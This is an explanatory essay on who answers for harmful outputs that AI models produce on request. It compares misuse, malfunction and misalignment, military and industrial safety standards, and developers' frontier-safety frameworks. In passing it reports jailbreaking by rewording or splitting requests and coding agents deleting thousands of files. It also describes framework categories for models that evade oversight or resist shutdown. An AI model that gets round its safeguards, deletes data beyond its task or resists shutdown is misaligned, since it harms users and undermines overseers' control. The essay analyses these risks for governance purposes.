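# Institutional responsibility for harmful outputs that frontier AI models produce on request

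## What is a harmful output that the model was meant to produce?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. It can write text and computer code, answer expert questions and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer by itself. Such a model can do harm by making a mistake, such as telling a nurse the wrong dose of a drug, or by competently helping someone who intends harm. A *requested harmful output* is a harmful output or action that a user asked for and the model carried out competently. Engineers, AI companies, regulators and courts each have some claim to deal with these outputs, and nobody has settled how they should divide the work.

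Suppose two people ask the same model for a working exploit, which is code that uses a flaw in some software to break into the computers that run it. One is a security tester hired by a company to break into its computers before a criminal does. The other is a thief who wants the same company's customer records. They type the same words and receive identical code.

Whether the model did what it was intended to do depends on whose intention counts. The tester and the thief both intended the code, since each asked for an exploit and got one that works. The developer (the organisation that trained the model) may be glad to help the tester but would not want to help the thief. The law also separates the two, but on different grounds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, defines penetration testing as a simulated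 attack by *authorised* experts, while its definition of hacking includes gaining *unauthorised* access. The authorisation is an agreement between the tester and the owner of the computers, and the code contains no record of it.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the response to a request for an exploit changed with the customer's level of access. The exploit was for a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. An ordinary user of GPT-5.5 got a warning or a refusal, with an offer of safer help such as a scanner for affected versions. A defender whom OpenAI had vetted got the exploit, a vulnerable server to try it on, and instructions. When the next request was to run the exploit against a live address, GPT-5.5 declined even for the vetted defender, but a more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, ran it and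 broke into the test service. OpenAI describes that version as trained mainly to refuse less, with no large gain in ability over GPT-5.5. In June 2026 Anthropic likewise released two versions of one underlying model, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, with safeguards lifted in some areas, for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

Arrangements like these, known as trusted access, let a developer act on its intention by checking who is asking. But a user's identity doesn't establish their purpose. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) notes that a user's intent is often hard to discern and may shift over time. A tester with good credentials can later become a thief. Refusing everyone also has a drawback. Bengio and colleagues warn that overly aggressive safeguards against cyber requests can hamper people who defend systems from attack.

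### Misuse, malfunction and misalignment

*Misuse* occurs when a person deliberately uses an AI model to cause harm. The thief's request is misuse and the tester's is not, although the model does the same thing for both. *Malfunction* occurs when a system fails to do what its specification requires. *Misalignment* occurs when a model pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developer did not intend.

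Misuse needs no fault in the machine. As *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts it, the system may work exactly as designed while human intent creates the risk. What the model contributes is a change in what the user can accomplish, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes schematically as

$$C_{\text{user,eff}} = f_{\text{amp}}(C_{\text{user}}, C_{\text{AI}}, X)$$

Here $C_{\text{user}}$ is what the user could do unaided, $C_{\text{AI}}$ is the model's capability, and $X$ is any outside access the user and model have, such as tools or accounts. The formula is not based on measured values, and it does not assume that a model's help always makes the user more capable. It shows what an accuser would have to establish. If the thief could have copied a working exploit from a website in five minutes, the model added very little. Showing how much it added requires a comparison with a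 stated baseline.

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories, the same three that Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, had used in an interim edition:

- **Misuse**, where people deliberately use AI systems to cause harm.
- **Malfunctions**, where AI systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways.
- **Systemic risks**, which come from widespread deployment across society and the economy, such as effects on jobs. (The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses the same phrase for something else: large-scale risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most capable general-purpose models.)

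They add that the categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. Misalignment, for example, has no category of its own and appears under malfunctions, as a possible cause of people losing control of an AI system. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) makes this arrangement explicit by dividing malfunctions into misalignment and "pure malfunction", in which a system stops working as intended for reasons other than misalignment.

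### Four cases

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats intent and competence as separate dimensions, so a model can succeed at something people do not want or fail at something they do want. Sorting actual cases requires considering both dimensions and specifying which people are meant.

| Case | Did the user ask for it? | Did the model behave as its developer trained it to? | Label |
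|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong drug dose | No | No | Malfunction |
| A requested phishing email | Yes | Usually yes | Misuse |
| An agent deletes files nobody told it to touch | No | No | Malfunction, perhaps misalignment |
| Weapons help from a model trained to refuse it | Yes | No | Misuse, plus a failed safeguard |

The drug dose is the easy case because the nurse and the developer both wanted the nurse to get the right number, and the model got it wrong. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Even here, the terminology is inconsistent. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) assigns wrong medical advice to AI safety and deliberate exploitation to AI security, but calls both "misuse". Bengio and colleagues define the safety of an AI system to include both misuse and malfunction. People can therefore agree on the facts of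 a case and still disagree about whether it is a "safety" problem.

A phishing email tricks its reader into giving away passwords or other sensitive data. Bengio and colleagues reproduce one that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote from an AI-written profile of its target. In it, the sender compliments a researcher on a recent paper about phishing, proposes a collaboration, links to the "project details" and gives an application deadline. Every line could appear in a genuine invitation. The developer wanted the model to be able to write courteous, well-targeted emails, and this one is fraudulent because of what the sender plans to do with the link. The developer may well forbid phishing in its terms of use, but unless the user announces the purpose, the request may contain nothing that would trigger a trained refusal.

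The case of the file-deleting agent at first seems similar to that of the drug dose. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most often, the user had given the company's coding agent full access to the computer without a sandbox (a barrier that limits what a program can reach). To set up a temporary folder, the agent tried to redefine the variable that holds the location of the user's home folder, but deleted the home folder instead. Sottiaux called this "an honest mistake". In *'I broke something'*, Fadilpašić reported in September 2026 that Anthropic's agent Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to the mishandling of junctions, which are links that make one folder appear inside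 another.

Both accounts describe slips, which are pure malfunctions in the sense used in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. Yet OpenAI's severity scale for GPT-5.6 counts deleting data as *misaligned* behaviour when a reasonable user would not expect the deletion and would strongly object to it. Either label can seem to fit because the result is the same whether an agent confuses two folders or removes files that block its task. Telling these cases apart requires examining how the agent came to delete the data.

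### Success for the user, failure for the developer

The weapons case is awkward because a model trained to refuse help with chemical weapons can still answer correctly when a user rewords the request or splits it into small steps that each look harmless. Bengio and colleagues report that users can still sometimes get harmful outputs this way, and they call writing prompts to bypass safeguards *jailbreaking*.

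For the user this is a success. The user set a task, and the model did it well. For the developer it is a failure, because the developer had also set a limit on which tasks the model should do, and the limit did not hold. The model's chemistry worked and its refusal did not. (Had the chemistry been wrong as well, that second failure would have protected the public.)

The definitions do not settle which description takes precedence. Bengio and colleagues define a malfunction as a failure to operate as intended by the "developer or user". If failing to do what either one intended is enough, a jailbroken model has malfunctioned, and the person who jailbroke it has also committed misuse. Their discussion of malfunctions supports this reading, since it mentions malicious actors who induce failures with inputs that evade safeguards. Whether the model is also misaligned depends on how broadly the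 term is defined. The model showed behaviour its developer did not intend, which is enough under the definition above. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), uses a narrower definition, under which the system must also cause the harm knowingly.

It is most useful to judge the case against the task and the limit separately. The output performs the task competently, so it is a requested harmful output, like the phishing email and the thief's exploit. But it also breaks the limit, which means a safeguard has failed, and an engineer can look for that failure and try to repair it. With the phishing email, there is often no such failure to find because no safeguard was in place.

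Making models more faithful to human wishes does not solve the problem. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI systems, and their foreseeable improvements, plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A model that carries out instructions more reliably does so for malicious users too. They also hold that alignment methods could in principle avoid this side effect, so the added risk comes from particular techniques.

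Sometimes the company behind a product wants the harmful output as much as the user does. "Nudify" apps, for example, are built to turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude, and Bengio and colleagues report that the vast majority of them explicitly target women. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* counts bad intent by the builder, as well as by the user, among the sources of intentional harm.

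### Who is involved, and who might deal with it

The tester's exploit could also come through a longer supply chain. One company trains the model and is the *developer*, which EU law calls the provider of the model. (Bengio and colleagues use "developer" more loosely, for anyone who designs, builds or adapts AI models or systems.) Another company builds a security product on the model and sells it under its own name, which makes it the *system provider*. The tester's employer buys and uses the product, and is the *deployer*. The tester, who types the request, is the *user*. If someone uses the exploit against a business without its consent, that business is the *victim*, and it may have no contract with anybody in the chain. The thief's chain may involve only a subscription to the developer's own chat service, with no other company in between.

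Four institutions could take charge of what the thief does:

- The developer's safety engineering can train the model to refuse, filter what goes in and comes out, and test those measures before release.
- The acceptable-use policy, the contract terms that state what customers may not do with a model, lets the company close the account of anyone who breaks them.
- Laws such as the EU AI Act can place duties on providers and deployers, whatever their contracts happen to say.
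- Criminal and civil law can punish the person who did the harm and order those responsible to compensate the victim.

All four can apply to one exploit, but the choice of which to rely on determines who has to act before anything goes wrong. Safety engineering makes this the responsibility of the developer, who can intervene in every request made through its own service but knows little about the person making it. Under criminal law, the thief is responsible for refraining from the theft.

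Whether a harm was intentional also determines who investigates it and how. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* pairs unintentional harms with the analysis of failure causes, and intentional ones with customer identity checks and the detection of malicious use. An engineer who examines the deleted home folder will find a mishandled variable, but examining the thief's exploit will only show that the code works. Explaining the second harm requires an investigation of the thief by people with the power to search and question.

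Deciding who should compensate a victim is harder when the model did what its user asked. A victim of a malfunction can at least point to a product that failed. When the harm was requested, the victim has a claim against the user, who may be untraceable or unable to pay, and then has to ask whether a company further up the supply chain owes anything. Agents complicate this further. Bengio and colleagues describe liability for the harm agents cause as a challenge for policymakers, particularly where several agents interact and it may be hard to tell when and how a failure occurred.

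People who misuse a model can be punished only if someone can identify them. Bengio and colleagues report that it is difficult to trace AI-generated content to the person who made it, especially when that person used an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The developer cannot recall such a model after release, and users can run it where nobody is monitoring, so the developer has to take most of its precautions before someone misuses the model.

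## Does safety engineering cover harm that a system is asked to do?

Safety engineers have worked for decades to prevent harm from railways, chemical plants, aircraft and weapons. With a few exceptions, their standards define the harm they are responsible for as accidental. Most of these definitions therefore exclude the thief's exploit, which works because a user asked for a working exploit. A developer who adopts the methods of safety engineering may also adopt its definitions.

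### Hazards and mishaps

The US military sets out its approach in the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually known by its number, MIL-STD-882E. The standard covers hardware and software from design to disposal. Its foreword commits the department to protecting personnel from "accidental death, injury, or occupational illness" while it carries out its missions. Two definitions in section 3.2 build the same limit into the engineering:

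- A **hazard** is a "real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned event" (or a series of them) resulting in death, injury, occupational illness, damage to equipment or property, or damage to the environment.
- A **mishap** is an event or series of events resulting in "unintentional" death, injury or any of those other losses.

Engineers who follow the standard look for hazards, estimate the risk from each, and then remove the hazard or reduce the risk. The standard defines risk as a combination of a mishap's severity and its probability. When a bomb kills the enemy soldiers it was meant to kill, their deaths add nothing to the calculated risk, however many die, because intended deaths are not mishaps.

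The previous edition, the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), already had this exclusion, since it defined a mishap as an "unplanned event". The 2012 edition added one exception, which counts environmental damage from *planned* events as a mishap. Its drafters could therefore have included other kinds of planned harm, but they did not.

Neither definition states whose plan or intention counts. If a soldier deliberately shoots a comrade, the soldier planned the death but the army did not. Someone could stretch "unplanned" to cover that death, and again to cover the thief's crime, which the developer did not plan. "Unintentional death" is harder to stretch, since the soldier meant to kill.

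Some of the usual tools would also fit badly. In rules for one of its test centres, the Department of the Air Force (2026) puts the probability of human error in safety-critical work at between 0.001 and 0.1, and it limits how much credit analysts may give to a safeguard that depends on a person. These figures describe accidental errors, whereas someone acting deliberately, such as a thief, will try another method after failing and keep using the one that works.

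The 2012 text is still in use with one amendment, Change 1, which the Department of Defense issued on 27 September 2023. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. The group was to recommend whether to revise the standard, cancel it in favour of a civilian one, or replace parts of it. In May 2026 the Department of the Air Force was still applying MIL-STD-882E with Change 1.

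### Faults, shortcomings and abuse

Civilian standards start from a broader definition of a hazard. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide to safety for people who write standards, defines it as a potential source of harm, which could include a thief or a model that helps one. But Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues point out in *AI Hazard Management* (2023) that individual industries adapt this definition to their own needs, usually by narrowing it.

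IEC 61508 deals with electrical, electronic and programmable systems that keep equipment safe. One example is a system that shuts off the flow into a tank when the pressure climbs too high. Shutting off the flow is a *safety function*: a function whose job is to keep a system safe, and whose own failure rate engineers can specify and test. Suppose the pressure climbs too high once in ten years, and the shut-off fails on one in a thousand of those occasions. The expected rate of burst tanks is then

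$$f_{\text{burst}} = f_{\text{demand}} \times P_{\text{fail}} = 0.1 \times 0.001 = 0.0001 \text{ per year}$$

or one burst in 10,000 years. IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four levels by numbers of this sort. For functions that rarely come into play, the lowest level requires fewer than one failure in ten demands, and the highest fewer than one in ten thousand. The arithmetic assumes that nobody is raising the pressure on purpose at the moments when the shut-off is stuck, so anyone who wanted to treat a model's refusal as a safety function would need a failure rate measured against people who go looking for those moments.

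ISO 26262 applies functional safety to the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. Schnitzer and colleagues explain that it defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by a *malfunction*, meaning behaviour that departs from the intended design. (*Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (LaRue and Ruiz, 2025) notes that MIL-STD-882 covers more types of hazard.) Driver-assistance systems exposed a gap in the ISO 26262 definition, because a camera can have no fault and still fail to detect a pedestrian. The industry filled the gap with ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", which covers harm that occurs without a fault.

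| What happens | Is there a fault in the car? | Which standard covers it? |
|---|---|---|
| A broken sensor makes the car brake hard on an empty motorway | Yes | ISO 26262 |
| Low sun dazzles a working camera and the car misses a pedestrian | No | ISO 21448 |
| A driver trusts the lane-keeping system too much and stops watching the road | No | ISO 21448, as foreseeable misuse |
| A driver steers into a crowd on purpose | No | Neither |

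The third row uses "misuse" in a weaker sense than the deliberate misuse of an AI model. In safety standards, foreseeable misuse means using a product in a way its maker did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour. The inattentive driver wants to get home. (EU law on AI has its own version of the phrase.)

The scope clause of ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use. Zhao (2026) makes the same distinction in *此安全非彼安全* (roughly, "this safety is not that safety"), a survey of Chinese and international standards. Its table of risk sources lists faults, performance limits and foreseeable misuse under safety, and attackers, insiders and abusers under security. The British government made a similar distinction in February 2025 when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security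 Institute and stressed its work on national security and criminal misuse.

The phishing email doesn't fit within security engineering either. Zhao borrows a rule of thumb from the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby: safety concerns harm that a system does to its environment, and security concerns harm that the environment does to the system. The sender of the phishing email hasn't harmed the model by breaking in, stealing its weights or corrupting its data. The problem looks like one of safety because the system's output harms a stranger, but it also looks like one of security because the source is a malicious person. Engineers in each profession can therefore find a reason in their own textbooks to think that the other profession is handling it.

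Safety engineers sometimes consider malicious people. IEC 61508 calls for analysts to include malevolent action when they search for hazards, and to carry out a security analysis if such a threat is reasonably foreseeable. Zhao gives the example of an attacker who bypasses the signature check on a car's software updates and changes the threshold at which the car registers an obstacle. The engineers' argument that the car is safe then no longer holds, even though the original hazard analysis contained no mistake. But this attacker does harm by making the machine misbehave, whereas the thief who requests an exploit wants the machine to work as it should.

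At least one engineering framework for AI has already inherited the same limit. Schnitzer and colleagues at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich define AI hazards as the underlying causes of a system's inability to uphold its intended functionality. A model that writes a fluent phishing email has upheld its functionality, so nothing about this counts as a hazard under their definition.

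A developer could bring requested harm within safety engineering by writing a longer specification. Schnitzer and colleagues do this for fairness. They include treating applicants alike whatever their gender in the intended functionality of a CV-screening tool, so a biased tool is malfunctioning. A developer could similarly specify that its model gives working exploits only to people with permission to test the target. Giving one to a thief would then be a malfunction, and hazard analysis would apply. But while engineers can test for bias by running the tool on a set of CVs, to test the exploit rule they need to know who has permission. That depends on an agreement between two other parties, and the longer specification doesn't give engineers this information.

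### Three reviews of a weapon

Munitions are the hardest case for a standard about accidents because they must be able to cause harm to be useful. Armed forces have long dealt with this problem by assigning different questions to different people.

Engineers ask whether a weapon could cause an accident. In the United States, the army, navy and air force have their own weapon safety boards, and the Department of Defense's *Joint Services Weapon Safety Review (JSWSR) Process* (2014) describes how the boards jointly review weapons that more than one service will use. The boards draw on specialist authorities for fuzes and for software. The weapon's programme staff normally submit safety data at least 45 days before the meeting, present it in about two hours and receive written findings. The boards must review a weapon before troops use it, and again when a change, including a software update,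 could affect its safety. Officials in the acquisition chain then decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Most of the people this process protects are on the weapon's own side, such as gun crews and sailors who live above the magazine, though MIL-STD-882E also requires analysts to consider the public.

Lawyers who review new weapons assess the harm a weapon is meant to do. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own rules require legal reviews of new weapons. A shell designed to wound with fragments that X-rays cannot detect would fail such a review in most countries, even if it were safe to store. Lawyers consider only normal or expected use. The committee that drafted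 Article 36 recorded that states need not foresee every possible misuse, since people can misuse almost any weapon.

Commanders are responsible for each actual use of a weapon. US policy requires even weapons that select their own targets to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise judgment over the use of force, according to DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*.

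An artillery fuze should keep the shell inert until it is well clear of the gun. Suppose a worn lock lets the shell arm in the barrel, and it bursts beside the crew. The worn lock is the hazard and the burst is the mishap. Because the burst could kill someone, it belongs in the standard's worst severity category, "catastrophic". Fuze specialists can test other shells from the same batch to find out how often the lock fails, then redesign it. The Department of the Air Force prescribes an order for such repairs: change the design if possible, then add physical barriers, then warning devices, and only then rely on procedures and training.

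Now suppose that the fuze works. An officer orders the crew to fire at a hospital full of patients, and the shell clears the gun, arms on time and bursts on target. The specialists will find no fault in the fuze, and every improvement they made to its reliability raised the chance that this order would succeed. The lawyers have no reason to withdraw their approval of the shell either, because it has plenty of lawful uses. The people to investigate are the officer and anyone who knowingly carried out the order.

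Safety engineering has recently begun to address a third case, which falls between these two. A crew fires a guided missile at a building that is a lawful target, and a family walks up to it while the missile is in the air. The missile has no fault, and nobody intends to kill the family. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, traces Change 1 of MIL-STD-882E to a departmental plan for reducing civilian harm. The plan called for safety reviews to consider features such as a pre-planned way to abort after launch, or an explosive yield that crews can scale. Change 1 adds civilian harm to the standard's foreword and to the requirements that programmes must identify. It defines the term as civilian casualties and damage to civilian objects resulting from military operations, whether or not the weapon failed. Hales lists no change to the definitions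 of hazard and mishap.

So the department gave safety engineers some responsibility for harm that a working weapon does by adding a requirement, without changing what counts as a mishap. An AI developer could do the same. But a feature like an abort button, which helps a commander who wants to spare the family, does not stop an officer who wants to hit the hospital.

### How far the comparison with weapons holds

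The military arrangement, in which engineers prevent accidents and somebody else answers for requested harm, depends on a state that buys the weapon, a declared purpose and a chain of command. A general-purpose model sold to the public has none of these, though its developer might like the same arrangement.

Who buys a system affects who accepts its risk. Under MIL-STD-882E, a "user representative" must concur before an official formally accepts a hazard. When a weapon goes into service, this representative is a command or agency that the Department of Defense has designated to represent the weapon's users, and it ranks level with the official. The gun crew is therefore represented in the decision. Future victims of phishing have no such representative when a company decides to release a model. The company accepts the risk on their behalf and also collects the revenue.

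Safety engineers and lawyers both start from a system's declared purpose. Hazard analysis under MIL-STD-882E covers the system's "intended use or application" and its operating environment, and a legal review needs an expected use to assess. An artillery shell's use and environment can be described in a few pages. A general-purpose model's intended use is more or less anything a person can do with text, code and a computer, so its developer can list the forbidden purposes but not all the permitted ones.

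The fuze specialists can reasonably leave the hospital to others because the officer is in a chain of command, with superiors who train the officer, set rules for opening fire and can order a court martial. The thief has no superior, and can open a new account if the developer closes the old one.

This suggests that if AI engineers leave requested harm alone, there may be no one else to deal with it before the damage occurs. The comparison also fails for a more basic reason. Armed forces leave intended harm out of the definition of a mishap because they buy weapons to cause it. Apart from the makers of nudify apps and the like, developers don't train models to serve people like the thief. A shell has to explode to be useful, but a developer can try to prevent requested harm and still have a useful product.

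A model also receives more information than a fuze does. An ordinary fuze responds to acceleration, time or impact, which are the same whether the target is a hospital or an ammunition dump. A model processes the words of the request. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave a vetted defender an exploit and then declined to run it against a live address, it applied a check at the moment of use, which in the military case only the crew or the officer could have done. The check is unreliable because people can lie about their purposes, but engineers can work on improving it. The weapons comparison supports the view that somebody has to judge the purpose for which a working machine is used, and that testing the machine for faults cannot replace that judgment. It gives much weaker support to the idea that the machine's builders can leave the judgment entirely to others.

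### The case for a wider safety engineering

Some safety engineers have never accepted a narrow definition of their field. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* from the perspective of *system safety*, a tradition that owes much to the engineer Nancy Leveson. The tradition's central claim is that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people who use it, the rules they work under and their surroundings, whereas reliability can belong to a single component such as a model.

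A system can be reliable or safe without being both. Weather models are sometimes wrong, yet aircraft that depend on them fly safely because crews can update the forecasts with fresh measurements and pilots train for sudden changes. A face recognition system can work perfectly for somebody who uses it to marginalise a group of people. Dobbe is describing a requested harmful output here, though not under that name. Improving only the system's accuracy would make the harm worse.

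Dobbe wants engineers to set safety goals for the whole system and derive the model's requirements from them. This allows for remedies that engineers would never find by testing the model alone, such as protocols, training requirements for users, and bans. It also implies that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, because a claim about the safety of software means nothing without a context of use, and a general-purpose model has no particular context. For many safety-critical jobs, Dobbe would prefer simpler models that engineers can analyse.

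To apply this approach to the thief's exploit, an engineer might draw the boundary of the system wide enough to include the developer's service, the person asking and the owner of the target computers. The safety goal would be that nobody gets a working exploit for computers they have no permission to test. The engineer would then ask how each safeguard could fail, including the identity check at sign-up, the model's refusal, the monitoring of accounts and the report to the police. This analysis does not require a fault in the model. The engineer could use existing methods for analysing safety and security together. Zhao's list of these includes STPA-Sec, a security version of a hazard analysis technique that the Air Force's test-centre rules recommend considering for software.

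The approach also has weaknesses. Dobbe describes a system as a set of things that act together towards a common goal, but the thief and the owner of the computers share no goal. The thief also adapts to the engineer's controls, unlike a natural hazard such as bad weather. Most of the remedies are outside the engineer's control. An engineer can conclude that the police should hear about a suspicious account, but cannot make them act. The claim that general-purpose AI cannot be safe is useful to a hospital choosing software, but much less useful for dealing with a model that anyone can already subscribe to. Dobbe mostly discusses unreliable and inscrutable models and gives only a brief example of malicious use, so someone still needs to work out in detail the case for applying system safety to requested harm.

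Whether such work counts as "AI safety" affects who gets funding and whom governments consult. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, compare several conceptions of the field. On the Safety Conception, research belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. On the Engineering Conception, AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. They argue that the Engineering Conception must define the field by its methods, because defining it by safety engineering's aim of reducing harm would make it the same as the Safety Conception. On this reading, research qualifies only to the extent that it applies methods distinctive of safety engineering, which identifies hazards, analyses their likelihood and recommends ways to reduce the risk.

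Much existing work fails that test. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list theoretical arguments about the goals that advanced AI might pursue, attempts to quantify the risks, philosophical work on what AI should be aligned to, and proposals to license models by the computing power used to train them. People in the field treat all of these as safety research. The Engineering Conception would also divide work on requested harm oddly. Research on why a model refused a request but complied when it was reworded would qualify as safety research, since it concerns the reliability of a component, but a proposal about who should have access to the model might not.

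Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the Safety Conception, partly because it explains what the field's projects have in common and partly because they expect it to reduce harm more effectively. The second reason is a prediction, which they support with philosophical argument rather than data. Two of the definitions they cite as close to the Safety Conception still refer to "unintended" behaviour. One comes from an influential 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, and the other from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. Their wording is very close to "unintentional" in MIL-STD-882E and would again exclude the phishing email.

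Harding and Kirk-Giannini place work on accountability largely outside even the Safety Conception, because the main aim of that work is justice for people whom AI systems have already harmed. Getting a phishing victim's money back would not count as AI safety under either definition.

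## How do developers' frameworks divide misuse from misalignment?

The largest AI developers already treat some of the harm that users request as their own safety problem. They explain how in published frameworks, which describe what a company will do as its models grow more dangerous. A framework usually lists a few domains, such as biological weapons, and sets a *capability threshold* for each, which is the level of ability at which the company calls for stronger protection. In some frameworks, developers also ask for a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable in a stated setting.

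Capability thresholds easily cover competent help for a criminal because they start from what a model does well, whereas MIL-STD-882E starts from conditions that could lead to an unplanned event. A model that gets its chemistry wrong falls below the threshold for chemical weapons, and it moves closer as its answers improve. Developers also worry about models that do harm nobody requested. They mostly agree that this is a different problem from misuse, but they draw the boundary in different places.

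### Four areas of risk

Shah and colleagues gave the division its most explicit form in their 2025 paper on the safety of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). They distinguish four areas:

- **Misuse**: a user instructs the model to do harm, against the developer's intention.
- **Misalignment**: the model knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend.
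- **Mistakes**: the model does harm without knowing that it will.
- **Structural risks**: harm comes out of the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, and no single one of them is at fault.

The scheme sorts risks by which party, if any, intends harm, because that affects the remedy. The developer tries to keep dangerous capabilities from malicious users by testing for those capabilities, securing the model's weights (its trained parameters), restricting access and monitoring use. To address misalignment, it trains the model to behave better and uses security measures to limit the damage if that training fails. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary engineering practice, such as testing, to deal with most mistakes. They leave structural risks to other work.

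Under this scheme, the nurse's wrong drug dose is a mistake and the phishing email is misuse. The deleted home folder is a mistake if the agent mishandled a variable, as Sottiaux described, but it would be misalignment if the agent had known the user would object. Shah and colleagues accept that the areas overlap. For instance, a misaligned model might enlist a criminal to help it copy its weights out of the company.

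### Google's two chapters

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) turns much of this into company policy. It has one chapter on misuse and another on "machine learning R&D and misalignment", and each chapter's notes refer readers to a different section of the DeepMind paper for suitable safeguards. It has no chapter on mistakes and mentions structural risks only as something that AI-driven AI research could make worse.

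Google defines misuse risk by the person responsible, as the risk of "threat actors using critical capabilities of deployed or exfiltrated [stolen] models to cause harm". The misuse chapter of its framework covers three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The other chapter covers models that could greatly speed up AI research, and models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that Google cannot rule out that they will undermine human control.

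The chapter that covers a risk affects when safeguards are required. If a new Google model crosses the threshold for cyberattacks, staff must build safeguards before outsiders get it. These may include refusal training, monitoring, account moderation and identity checks. Staff must also test the safeguards, write a safety case and persuade an internal governance body that the remaining risk is acceptable. None of this is required before Google's own employees use the model. If the model instead crosses a threshold for AI research or misalignment, a similar review must also precede "high-risk internal deployments", such as employees using the model to automate AI research or build the company's security infrastructure.

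Google judges that its baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, deal effectively with employees who misuse a model at work, and that it needs nothing more at this stage. It takes more precautions against employees who might steal the model's weights. For models above the misuse thresholds, the security it recommends may include dedicated insider-risk teams and identity checks on staff with sensitive access.

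Google recommends stronger security for models that could fully automate its AI research than for models that could help with biological weapons, because the likely adversaries differ. It expects weapons help to matter most to people with few or moderate resources, who it thinks are unlikely to be able to steal the weights. A rival state might well be able to, and would have more use for a model that automates AI research.

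The chapters overlap. Google lists misuse among the dangers that automated AI research would increase, and the second chapter's safeguards are in addition to measures against large-scale misuse.

### OpenAI's two columns

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, makes the division later, when OpenAI chooses safeguards. It starts from three "tracked categories" of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" threshold, where a model significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and a "Critical" threshold, where it opens a new route. In choosing safeguards, OpenAI then separates harm caused by a malicious user from harm caused by a misaligned model acting autonomously.

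It then lists, in two columns, the claims it might make to show that a model is safe enough to deploy. On the risk from malicious users, OpenAI could argue that the model refuses reliably, that monitoring would catch abusers before they did too much damage, or that the people with access are trustworthy. On the risk from a misaligned model, it could argue that the model cannot carry out harmful tasks alone, applies human values in unfamiliar settings, follows instructions, lacks the necessary permissions, or that overseers would stop it.

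The claim about following instructions shows why OpenAI needs both the misuse and misalignment columns: an argument that works in one can weaken the case in the other. Obedience protects people from a model with aims of its own, provided that the instructions rule out severe harm. But obedience to a thief endangers them, a problem Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung raised about alignment techniques in general.

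OpenAI's triggers for cyber capability resemble Google's. A model rated High needs safeguards against misuse for external deployment and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. The entry for High biological capability mentions only misuse, and the entry for High self-improvement requires only security controls. At Critical, OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, which must withstand malicious insiders, malicious outsiders and misaligned models.

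OpenAI keeps a secondary list of capabilities that it studies but does not formally track, and it defines one of them without separating misuse from misalignment. "Autonomous replication and adaptation" is a model's ability to survive, resist shutdown, gather resources and commit crimes, "whether when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative".

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets legal requirements such as California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI (2026) stressed in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The newer document covers cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control includes a model evading its developer or user, and autonomous conduct that would count as murder, assault,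 extortion or theft if a person did it. A person who stole with a model's help would thus come under cyber offence, if the theft were large enough, while a model that stole unprompted would come under loss of control.

The chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) category in OpenAI's framework covers accidents as well as attacks, so it includes some unintended harm, whereas other frameworks treat CBRN as misuse. The framework applies to models that OpenAI has released and "in some cases" to internal models, where the risk is that a model will get around oversight.

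### The rewrite after the Hugging Face break-in

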